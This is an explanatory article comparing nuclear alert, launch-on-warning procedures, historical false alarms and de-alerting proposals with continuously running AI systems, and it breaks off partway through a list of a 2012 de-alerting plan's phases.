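# Nuclear alert and de-alerting compared with continuously running AI

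## What nuclear alert and always-on AI mean

Nuclear alert is the practice of keeping nuclear weapons ready for launch at short notice. The United States and Russia keep a large part of their long-range missiles this way day and night, even in peacetime, with warheads fitted and crews on duty. Since the end of the Cold War, former officials, scientists and some presidential candidates have proposed de-alerting, or taking those missiles off alert, so that a leader who hears of an incoming attack has longer to find out whether the report is true. Artificial intelligence has raised a similar worry that machines may act faster than the people responsible for them can judge. De-alerting looks like an obvious remedy to borrow, but whether it would work for AI depends on how closely a running AI system resembles a missile waiting to be launched.

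### Alert posture and launch on warning

A state's alert posture is how many nuclear weapons it keeps ready to launch and how quickly it can launch them. Some states store their warheads in depots, apart from the missiles, while others keep missiles in silos, fuelled, armed and ready to launch on order. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), a report for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, described US and Russian land-based missiles, and many of the submarine-based ones, as technically prepared to fly within minutes of a command decision.

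The reason for such speed is mostly that silos cannot move and the adversary knows where they are. An intercontinental ballistic missile, the land-based type that can cross from one country to the other, takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time the side under attack can still fire the missiles that the attack would destroy. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. US documents use the term launch under attack, which also refers to firing before impact, although it sounds as though the first warheads have already exploded.

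High alert gives a president the option to launch on warning but doesn't require it, and US policy has tried to keep having that option separate from planning to use it. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a 2013 report to Congress that directed the Defense Department to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning while keeping the ability to do it. The two sides of the alert debate disagree about how much this distinction would matter in a real crisis, with only minutes to decide.

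De-alerting is any physical or procedural change that lengthens the time needed to launch a nuclear weapon. Storing warheads away from their missiles is a physical change. Extending a submarine crew's notice to fire from minutes to several days is a procedural one. Unlike disarmament, de-alerting lets the owner keep the weapon and restore it to readiness later. This reversibility makes de-alerting acceptable to people who would never give the weapons up, but opponents of de-alerting distrust that reversibility.

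### The dispute over "hair-trigger"

Critics of the present posture call it hair-trigger alert, a phrase the US government rejects. On 9 October 2007, Christina Rocca, a US ambassador, told a committee of the United Nations General Assembly that American nuclear forces were not on hair-trigger alert and never had been. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who had spent much of his career since then studying nuclear command, responded four days later in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (Blair, 2007).

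Blair's rebuttal was partly about hardware. He pointed out that missiles in silos launch as soon as they receive a few short computer signals, and that sending the signals takes a few keystrokes and the turning of two keys. But most of the rebuttal was about people. Warning crews, commanders and finally the president would all face deadlines so tight that much of the process has to follow a script. Blair called this "going to war by checklist", with little margin for human or technical error. He quoted George Lee Butler, the general who commanded US strategic forces in the early 1990s, as saying that the system "powerfully biased" a president towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. Blair granted that both countries impose very strict safeguards against unauthorized launch, but argued that nobody can say how much protection they give, because the command systems are so complex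 and reviewers keep finding serious deficiencies in them.

Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, objected to the term "hair trigger" in written answers published by Arms Control Today as *Text of Nov. 28 E-mail from Strategic Command responding to ACT's questions* (2007). It said the term ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps required before an alert missile can be launched, including coded controls and a rule that no one person can act alone. It preferred "day-to-day alert", and noted that this applied only to the 450 Minuteman missiles then in silos and a small number of submarines, not to any bombers. The command also denied that a president would ever have to choose between using the missiles and losing the means to retaliate, because submarines at sea could still deliver an overwhelming response if an attack destroyed the silos. Strategists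 call weapons that can withstand a first strike in this way a survivable force.

Blair and Strategic Command disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Strategic Command agreed that the Minuteman force is designed to be able to respond before enemy missiles hit it. Blair overstated the scale when he wrote that the US posture was geared to firing "thousands of weapons" within minutes. Strategic Command denied this, and Blair's own count was 1,382 American warheads, or 2,654 including Russian ones. The serious disagreement is about the submarines. They do relieve the pressure to save the silo missiles, but Blair also worried about the command network, because if a president waits, the attack may cut the links needed to send any order.

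Part of the disagreement is over what "hair-trigger alert" means. Lewis (2007) describes an official answer that defined it as any status allowing launch in a less than deliberate manner, without the stringent safeguards. By that definition, US forces cannot be on hair-trigger alert because they have the safeguards, and Lewis called the definition "wonderfully circular". In *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, Lewis (2007) also doubted that the phrase was helpful, though he agreed with Blair about how commanders might perform under great stress. In a later paper, Lewis and Andrew Brown treat the term as a subjective judgement that weighs the risk of a mistaken or unauthorized launch against the benefit of having forces ready.

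A hair trigger on a gun fires at the slightest touch. The phrase is a poor description of the nuclear launch mechanism, which needs a presidential order, matching codes and a crew acting together. It describes the launch timetable better. In any case, politicians have used the phrase when it suited them. George W. Bush, whose administration Rocca represented, said as a candidate in May 2000 that the country should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status", according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Weapons Alert Status Debated*.

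### How many weapons are on alert

Governments disclose little about how many nuclear warheads they keep on alert, so the public figures are estimates by independent researchers. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 of the world's total of about 12,187 warheads were on high operational alert in January 2026, nearly all of them American or Russian. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally at the Federation of American Scientists, now puts the number on alert at about 2,100. The same researchers worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

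Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 400 US Minuteman missiles in silos, with one warhead each, in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*. Eight to ten US missile submarines are usually at sea, and four or five of those are probably on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, each with around 90 warheads. That makes roughly 760 to 850 American warheads available within minutes. Another four or five submarines could join those on alert in hours or days. US bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, but about 300 warheads are stored at their bases.

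Russia accounts for most of the rest. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's long-range missiles in silos and aboard submarines remain armed and ready to launch within minutes. It assigns about 892 warheads to land-based missiles and 704 to submarine missiles, but some of the submarines will be in port at any given time. Subtracting the American share from the world figure leaves roughly 1,250 to 1,450 for Russia, France and Britain together, with only a small share British or French. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin spoke of keeping Russia's shorter-range weapons on "constant alert" as well, but the researchers have seen no indication that the warheads have left the storage depots.

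Britain and France also keep weapons on alert, at lower readiness. Britain's nuclear force is entirely sea-based, with one submarine on patrol at all times carrying about 40 warheads. The UK government told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2025 that its patrolling submarines are at several days' notice to fire and that it has not aimed their missiles at any state since 1994. Leaving the missiles untargeted adds very little delay, since, as SIPRI points out, a crew could load target coordinates in moments. Several days' notice would be a real delay, but outsiders cannot verify it. Less information is available about France. *New Report*, Kristensen's Obama-era summary of a study he wrote with Matthew McKinzie, placed both countries below the United States and Russia in readiness. France normally keeps the weapons for its one aircraft carrier ashore, though they could be loaded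 at short notice. The world figure for warheads on high alert includes British ones despite their lower readiness, so it is not strictly a count of weapons that could be launched within minutes.

These estimates are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads under its own counting rules and required the two governments to exchange data and admit inspectors. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and its last declared figure, 1,549 warheads, dates from September 2022. Russia has said it intends to stay within the old limits for now, but the United States turned down an offer to do so jointly. The treaty never regulated alert, so a government could comply whether all or none of its deployed missiles were ready to fire.

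### Always-on AI

Always-on AI is AI that runs continuously as part of ordinary work and provides value by being used. It counts as always-on even if it is sometimes idle, because other people's work has come to depend on a steady supply of its output and a stoppage would quickly affect that work.

A familiar business example is the model a bank uses to check card payments for fraud, which scores each purchase, day or night, before the bank approves it. An intelligence agency may run software that transcribes intercepted speech, translates it and picks out the passages an analyst should read first. The intercepts keep arriving even when no analyst is working.

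The nuclear forces themselves provide the military example. Kristensen and Korda note that machine learning now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, and that outside observers assume its main role is support: predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators, and routinely monitoring the forces. A maintenance model reads sensor data from machinery and warns technicians when a part is likely to fail. It plays no part in launch decisions, and it is useful on ordinary days, which are most days.

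### Readiness, use and rest

A nuclear weapon serves its owner by being ready but unused, and if it is ever fired, deterrence has failed. A missile that has sat in its silo for forty years has done what its owner wanted, whereas a fraud-detection model left idle that long would have been a waste of money. Strategists sometimes describe the military's task as an always/never dilemma, which Brown and Lewis trace to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver: the weapons must always work when a leader orders their use, and must never go off by accident, without authorization or through a miscalculation.

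The UK government's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* says it is wrong to claim that the deterrent is never used, because it protects the country "every hour of every day". This is partly right, since a deterrent continuously influences foreign leaders. But it influences them through what the missiles could do, and the missiles themselves do nothing in the meantime. The protection Britain claims comes from a submarine that nobody can find and that will not be able to fire for several days.

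A system has a resting state if it can do nothing and still keep most of its value to its owner. Nuclear weapons have one, and several governments rely on it. India and Pakistan are thought to store nearly all their warheads separately from their missiles, as China does with most of its own, and none of the three considers itself disarmed. De-alerting depends on this property because it makes a weapon less ready to launch in the expectation that the weapon will still deter.

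How far a weapon's readiness can safely be reduced is disputed. The same British document rejects a "dormant" deterrent, one that would put to sea only in a crisis, arguing that it would cost about as much, protect far less and might look like aggression when it sailed. A submarine already hidden at sea loses little by waiting for days, but one tied up at a pier is exposed to attack. Whether a resting weapon keeps "most of its value" therefore has to be judged case by case, and depends largely on whether it could survive an attack.

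The effect of suspending the fraud model is much simpler to work out. If it is off for an hour, the bank must either let that hour's payments through unchecked or delay them, and it can't recover the lost service. Pausing the translation software matters a little less because a backlog of recordings can wait, though some of their content will go out of date. The maintenance model could probably miss a day without much harm. While off, though, each system has no value to its owner except that it can be turned on again.

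Within the nuclear system, the warning network is a closer match for always-on AI than the missiles are. Its satellites and radars monitor for missile launches around the clock and are useful only while they are running. People who want more time for decisions propose changing the missiles, the plans or the crews' orders, because switching off the radars would defeat that purpose. De-alerting has thus been a remedy for the parts of the system that can stand down. Much of the AI now in daily use resembles the warning network, which cannot, so it is unclear whether such AI could be de-alerted at all.

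## How launch on warning works, minute by minute

A launch on warning has to happen before the attacking missiles land. Satellites detect the attack, radars confirm it, officers assess it and brief the president, the president chooses a response, and crews receive the order and fire. Because the missiles' flight time is fixed, the longer the other steps take, the less time the president has to decide.

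### From detection to launch

The first reports come from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Computers compare each heat signature with those of past launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), the satellites must therefore be sensitive enough to detect every launch, but not so sensitive that they overwhelm the crews with irrelevant reports.

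A 111-page Strategic Command instruction from 2011 deals with the same compromise. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarizes it from a redacted copy that Hayes's organization, the Nautilus Institute, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using the missile's position and heading to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. Operators can adjust the rate of mistaken reports but can never bring it to zero. Newer rules may have replaced the document, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. Even on a quiet shift, the satellite crews in Colorado see six to 20 missiles, and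 recent wars have produced hundreds in a day.

Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California then track the missiles. A radar cannot detect an intercontinental missile until the missile rises above the horizon, several minutes after satellites detect its engines. Radar alone gave the United States about 15 minutes' notice in the early 1960s, and satellites later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. Waiting for radar confirmation can therefore take up much of the missile's flight time.

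The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, must judge whether the continent is under attack. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater described the telephone conferences that accompanied this judgement. Duty officers at the main command posts first held a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the last stage, a missile attack conference, included the president, and at that time nobody had ever convened one.

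Once the president is on the line, senior commanders go through the strike options and their consequences. Planners have drawn up these options beforehand because there is no time to devise new ones. William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, complained about this when a launch-under-attack option was added to the war plan in the late 1970s. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he also argued that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that US missiles were under attack, and that the planned retaliation would hit "empty Soviet silos".

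The president's order then goes to the launch crews. Brown and Lewis estimate that the launch process takes two minutes for missiles in silos and 12 for those on submarines. Until a missile is launched, crews can still reverse most of the earlier steps by shutting down bomber engines and landing airborne command posts. A missile in flight has no recall signal and no self-destruct mechanism.

### The two-sensor rule

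The US warning system treats an attack as confirmed only after two independent kinds of sensor report it. The military calls this dual phenomenology because the sensors respond to different physical phenomena. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars detect echoes from its body. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool a satellite, but it produces no radar echo.

The 2011 instruction builds this rule into how commanders track the network's condition. It grades infrared and radar coverage separately. Each is green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 per cent, and red if it covers less than 25 per cent. A commander can therefore tell when radar is unlikely to confirm or contradict a satellite report.

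The standards are looser for shorter-range missiles aimed at US forces abroad. Those missiles arrive so quickly that commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. An operator normally has to take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. Hayes worries about this partly because the same satellites and ground stations also serve the strategic warning system, so a regional mistake could spread to it.

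The rule also has a gap, because two independent sensors may send their data through the same computers and communication lines. Both of the American false alarms described below began in this shared equipment.

### Decision time

Decision time is what remains of the missile's flight after the other steps:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + briefing + execution)

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for firing the silo missiles, which leaves at most 28 for everything else. They give the president "at most twelve minutes" of that, a figure from a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero, so detection, assessment and briefing together must take roughly 16 minutes.

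A submarine can fire from much closer. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) used a flight time of 15 minutes for missiles launched from nearby waters. If the earlier steps still took 16 minutes, they would take a minute longer than the flight, so no time would be left.

| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile at close range |
|---|---|---|
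| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection, assessment and briefing | −16 | −16 |
| Execution (silo missiles) | −2 | −2 |
| Decision time | 12 | none (−3) |

In practice the staff would hurry, and some of the steps would overlap. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom told his superior afterward that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Robert Gates, who worked on the same White House staff as Odom and later became defense secretary, put a president's decision time in that period at three to seven minutes.

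The table is simplified in one respect. Submarines near the coast would probably aim their missiles at radars, command posts and Washington, so the silos might still have most of their half hour. That extra time helps little if the president is dead or cannot reach the crews. The launch order therefore has to go out before the first warhead that could stop it lands, even if that warhead is not aimed at the silos.

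US submarines can survive an attack, so nobody has to launch their missiles on warning. Doing so would leave a president only two minutes to decide, even in an attack by intercontinental missiles, because the submarines need 12 minutes to fire. Russia has been under more time pressure. In 1997 Blair and colleagues estimated that Western submarines in the North Atlantic left Moscow less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide and send the order, with a few minutes for each step.

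The president therefore has at most twelve minutes, less any time officers spend checking a report. The two-sensor rule makes a warning more reliable partly by using time that someone could spend thinking about it, so de-alerting proposals try to remove the deadline instead of speeding up the checks.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack for testing had reached the live warning display. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* nevertheless repeats the usual explanation that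 a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter on how officers found the error. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the mismatch in less than a minute and declared the attack false in less than six minutes.

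Fighters had taken off by then, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bombers prepared to take off, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and nobody had ordered a higher alert. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records. In Gates's later account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

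NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Early on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. Other screens showed different numbers, including 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

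The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because no satellite or radar had detected a launch, NORAD's own warning screen was clear, and the numbers did not match any plausible attack. The alert still lasted 33 minutes. The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was running the same equipment to look for it. Bomber crews started their engines again, and that alert lasted 17 minutes.

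Hart and Goldwater reasonably concluded that the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine's mistake. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified records, makes those people's response look less reassuring. NORAD had assessed the data as false by 2:40 on the morning of 3 June, yet at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, which led to an airborne command post taking off in the Pacific. The senators accepted the explanation that the conference was a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. It seems more likely, as the reconstruction suggests, that the officers were working through checklists that had no entry for a display they did not trust.

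In his report on these alarms, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further since his report the year before. He was also concerned that repeated false alarms might lead crews to ignore a real one. NORAD changed the format of its test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

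On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from a US base in Montana, then four more. Sunlight reflected off cloud tops had set off its sensors. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he needed less than five. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, mainly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

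Petrov also pointed out that Soviet ground radars showed nothing. This was weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Physics Today notes, radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. He decided before radar could properly confirm or contradict the first sensor, and he could be certain only when no missiles arrived.

The alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, several levels of command stood between Petrov and any launch, and Soviet forces then planned mainly to retaliate after the first explosions. The popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore exaggerated. Still, he correctly judged the alarm to be false, on thin evidence and at a time of great tension between the United States and the Soviet Union.

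On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. On radar, the rocket resembled a US Trident missile, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* adds that its path would have suited a warhead meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an emergency.

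The alarm lasted about eight minutes. Blair and colleagues credit the radar crews, who kept tracking the rocket until they could see it was heading out to sea. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits Russian satellites, which were watching the US missile fields and detected no other launches. Both may have contributed. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but finds Moscow recognized the mistake quickly.

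Blair and colleagues also sketched how the false alarm over the Norwegian rocket might have led to nuclear war. In their fictional version, Yeltsin orders a launch, and Russian missiles leave their silos about 15 minutes after the rocket's launch. US satellites detect them at once, and radars confirm the attack. The American president hears the commanders' final recommendations and orders retaliation. The US missiles launch shortly before a warhead destroys Washington, some 45 minutes after the Norwegian launch. Every American step works correctly, but the two-sensor rule cannot help once the other side has acted on its own false alarm.

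### How a small yearly risk accumulates

Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch in any one year is p. The chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p, and if the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an illustrative risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one occurrence over 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 3 per cent.

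Nobody knows the true rate of mistaken launches. It depends on how often serious false alarms occur and how likely one is to get past every check. Some figures exist for the frequency of alarms. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US officers held 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America and four threat assessment conferences, by Hart and Goldwater's count. The only evidence on the chance that an alarm ends in a launch is that none has. If the risk of a mistaken launch were 5 per cent a year, the chance of going sixty years without one would be below one in 20. At 1 per cent a year, it would be slightly better than even. The record therefore rules out very high risks but doesn't show whether the risk is worrying or negligible.

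The formula also wrongly assumes that every year is alike. Officers in 1980 could dismiss a warning of 200 missiles partly because nothing else suggested a war. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same false alerts might have turned out worse during a serious confrontation with Moscow, when nervous officials could have launched bombers. Most of the danger may fall in a few weeks of crisis, which an average over quiet decades would not show.

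### China's early warning counterstrike

China is building the means to launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls early warning counterstrike. This would be a major change, because China has long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has all three elements of a rudimentary version in place:

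- early warning systems that can detect, characterize and track an incoming nuclear strike
- nuclear forces on alert that can launch at short notice
- a command structure that can process the warning quickly, decide on a response and send out launch orders

China does not yet appear to have adopted launch on warning. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that in December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that it could launch many from silos quickly. In public statements, China mentions better early warning and rapid response but does not confirm that it plans to fire before incoming missiles hit.

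It is also unclear whether China would wait for two kinds of sensor to agree. It has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably has no firm rule. Chinese military researchers write a great deal about fusing data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into one rapid assessment. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any single sensor, but it can also hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed the American false alarms. Richter and Tom rely on published technical papers, which are an uncertain guide to secret launch procedures, and they say they cannot judge with high confidence. Some Chinese officers have studied earlier false alarms. In 2021 a writer in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, cited those of 1980 and 1983 as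 a warning against automating nuclear retaliation.

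## How de-alerting adds time

A president has at most twelve minutes to decide on a launch on warning. De-alerting removes this deadline rather than extending it, because physical measures make a launch before impact impossible and procedural measures remove that option from the war plan.

Suppose a crew needs 18 hours, instead of two minutes, to ready and fire its missiles. Detection, assessment and briefing still take about 16 minutes of a half-hour flight, so the formula gives a decision time of almost minus 18 hours. No order could launch the missiles before the attack arrived, so the president would gain nothing by hurrying. Leaders "would have to wait out any alarm of an attack", as Blair and colleagues wrote in 1997. They would learn that an alarm was false when no warheads landed, and after a real attack the president would retaliate with whatever weapons had survived. De-alerting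 therefore makes sense only for a country that has forces able to survive an attack and a way to send them orders afterward.

### Changes to the hardware

The simplest physical measure is for a maintenance crew to pin open the safety switch in each Minuteman silo. The missile's engines can't ignite unless this switch is closed, and pinning it open cuts the missile off from launch signals sent from outside. To undo this, a crew has to travel to the silo, go inside, pull out the pin and close the switch. The US Air Force has already used this method, on its older Minuteman II missiles in 1991.

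Crews can also block the silo. Brown and Lewis list a proposal to bury silo lids under several metres of soil. Russian experts in the 1990s looked at immobilizing the lids. High-pressure gas opens a Russian silo lid, and if technicians remove the device that generates the gas, only a large crane can lift the lid. The experts also considered removing the battery that powers a missile's guidance system in flight, or replacing the pointed nose cone with a flat cover that would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying. These ideas appealed to them partly because the United States wanted warheads removed, and they said Russia had nowhere to store large numbers of them.

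Another approach is to remove a part that the weapon needs, such as the guidance unit that steers a missile. American submarine crews could remove these units at sea and keep them on board, but Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine. Some proposals involve removing the bottles of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's explosion. The missile could still fly, but the warhead would not work as designed.

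Submarines already have a lower alert level, called "modified alert". In 1997 about half the American missile submarines at sea were on modified alert while they travelled to their launch stations. Their crews needed about 18 hours to reach full alert, partly because they had to remove flood plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues suggested keeping most submarines on modified alert. Crews could also leave out the inverters, electronic devices that they fit to the launch tubes. Keeping the submarines out of range of their targets would add the time needed to sail back into range.

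Russia's truck-mounted missiles need different treatment because they can fire from inside their garages through sliding roofs. Technicians could alter the roofs or disable the launchers. The most thorough measure for any missile is to remove the warheads and store them elsewhere.

| Measure | Work needed to restore the weapon | How another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety switches pinned open | A crew visit to each silo | Inspection on site |
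| Silo covered with soil | Earth-moving at each silo | Satellite photographs, probably |
| Silo lid immobilized | A crane, or refitting the gas device | Inspection on site |
| Guidance units removed | Refitting each missile | Inspection, or electronic seals |
| Submarine on modified alert | About 18 hours | Very difficult at sea |
| Mobile launchers disabled | At least a few hours | Inspection on site |
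| Warheads stored apart | Days to weeks | Satellites and inspections |

Restoring one missile to alert is much quicker than restoring a whole force. A crew might remove the pin from one missile in an afternoon, but the United States has 400 Minuteman missiles and a limited number of maintenance crews, so the missiles would return to alert a few at a time. This gradual return is important to opponents of de-alerting, who fear a race to restore readiness.

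The easiest measures to check are mostly the slowest to undo. Removing warheads takes vehicles, cranes and weeks of activity that satellites can see, but satellites cannot see whether a switch has been pinned. Submarines are the hardest to check. Satellites can count the ones in port, but a submarine at sea is safe only while nobody knows where it is, and an inspector would need to know its location.

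Blair and colleagues could rely on inspections under START I, which was then in force and let each side visit the other's missile bases at short notice. With New START gone, the two governments would need a new agreement before either could check pins or guidance units. Electronic seals might reduce the number of visits by reporting over an encrypted satellite link whether anyone had put back a removed part, but in 1997 engineers still had to develop such seals.

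### Changes to the plan

Brown and Lewis doubt that de-alerting should start with hardware. In their view, slowing the weapons without changing the strategy could increase the pressure on a president in a crisis. They prefer "putting time on the clock" to slowing the weapons, and think a president could do this by issuing new guidance to the armed forces.

Current guidance requires nuclear forces to be able to respond promptly. Brown and Lewis would replace this with a requirement for several options, all based on the assumption that the United States would wait days or longer before retaliating with nuclear weapons. The forces would deploy and train on that assumption. The president could also ask for new options to fit the situation instead of choosing from a list written years before, a limitation that was one of Odom's complaints in 1979. Some weapons would stay on alert to let the president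 wait, since a submarine that could still fire a week later would make an immediate launch unnecessary.

Training may matter more than the wording. During the false alarm of June 1980, officers seem to have kept working through their checklists after judging the data wrong. If crews and commanders rehearsed waiting, following the checklist would mean waiting.

Guidance has two weaknesses as a form of de-alerting. A president can reverse it as quickly as he issued it, and a frightened president might do so within the same twelve minutes. Other governments also cannot verify it, so Russian planners would still see 400 missiles that could leave their silos in two minutes. But guidance needs no treaty or inspectors, and because the weapons stay ready, no one would have to rush to restore them.

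"Decide under attack" goes further by changing the president's order. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed it, and *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the case for it. A president who is warned of an attack may fear launching because of a false alarm, but also waiting until he can no longer give an order because he is dead or communications are down. Under the present arrangement, avoiding one danger increases the other, and a delayed order is meant to avoid both.

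The president would order a strike for a later time and could cancel it before then. He might include the submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground, to look less threatening if the warning turned out to be false. If he was fairly sure that the attack was real and doubted that the other forces would survive, he could send the bombers up too. Officers would then use the delay to compare more sensors, find out who had launched the missiles, and see whether any warheads landed. If none did, the president would call off the strike. If he died or lost contact, the forces would carry it out.

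The silo missiles can wait only if enough of them would survive an attack. The proposal relies on simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that hundreds of Minuteman missiles probably would. The United States adopted launch under attack in 1979 because planners feared that a Soviet strike would leave it unable to retaliate. If the simulations are right, that fear is now a much weaker reason for the policy. Submarines would make waiting possible even if the simulations are too optimistic.

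A delayed order also depends on communications after the president gives it. The strike goes ahead unless he cancels it, so a broken link could turn a false alarm into a war. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems, wait for the president's order and then cut communications. They reply that if the attack was not real, no explosions would have damaged the other channels, and the delay would give officers time to use them. That is plausible, but it makes the cancellation message as important as the launch order. They also do not say how long the delay should be. It would have to last longer than the incoming missiles' flight to be much use.

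### Proposals from 1997 to 2018

In 1997, Blair and colleagues proposed that the United States act first. Russian commanders feared that an American surprise attack would leave them only tens of missiles, so they planned to launch on warning. The proposal therefore began with the American weapons best able to destroy Russian silos and command posts. The United States would remove and store the warheads from its 50 MX missiles, ten per missile, and about 400 powerful W88 warheads from its submarines. It would also pin open the safety switches on roughly 500 Minuteman III missiles and immobilize them more thoroughly if Russia took similar steps.

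Eight submarines due for retirement would lose their warheads, and the others would carry four warheads per missile instead of eight. Every submarine at sea would need at least 24 hours to prepare a launch, and most would stay out of range of Russia. Six submarines would remain hidden at sea with 24 missiles each, carrying up to 576 warheads in total. Blair and colleagues considered this ample for deterrence, since each warhead could destroy the centre of a large city.

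Russia would then take the warheads off 46 SS-24 missiles and 15 submarines. It would immobilize the other silo missiles due for retirement, put its remaining submarines on at least 24 hours' notice, and disable its truck launchers so that restoring them would take a few hours. This would leave it with 128 to 400 warheads on two submarines at sea and nine to 18 on trucks hidden in the countryside. It would also have some 2,700 warheads in about 340 silos, and an attacker would have to hit the silos one by one. The United States would have to do more under the plan, but it had more weapons that could survive an attack. Blair and colleagues thought both countries could do most of the work within a year or two.

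Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, were more cautious. Their plan has five phases, which alternate between talking and acting:

1. The two governments jointly assess the readiness of their forces and the way their leaders would consult in a crisis. They also discuss missile defence, which worried Moscow.
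2. They declare de-alerting a shared goal, exchange more military observers, and have their weapons laboratories work together on verification.
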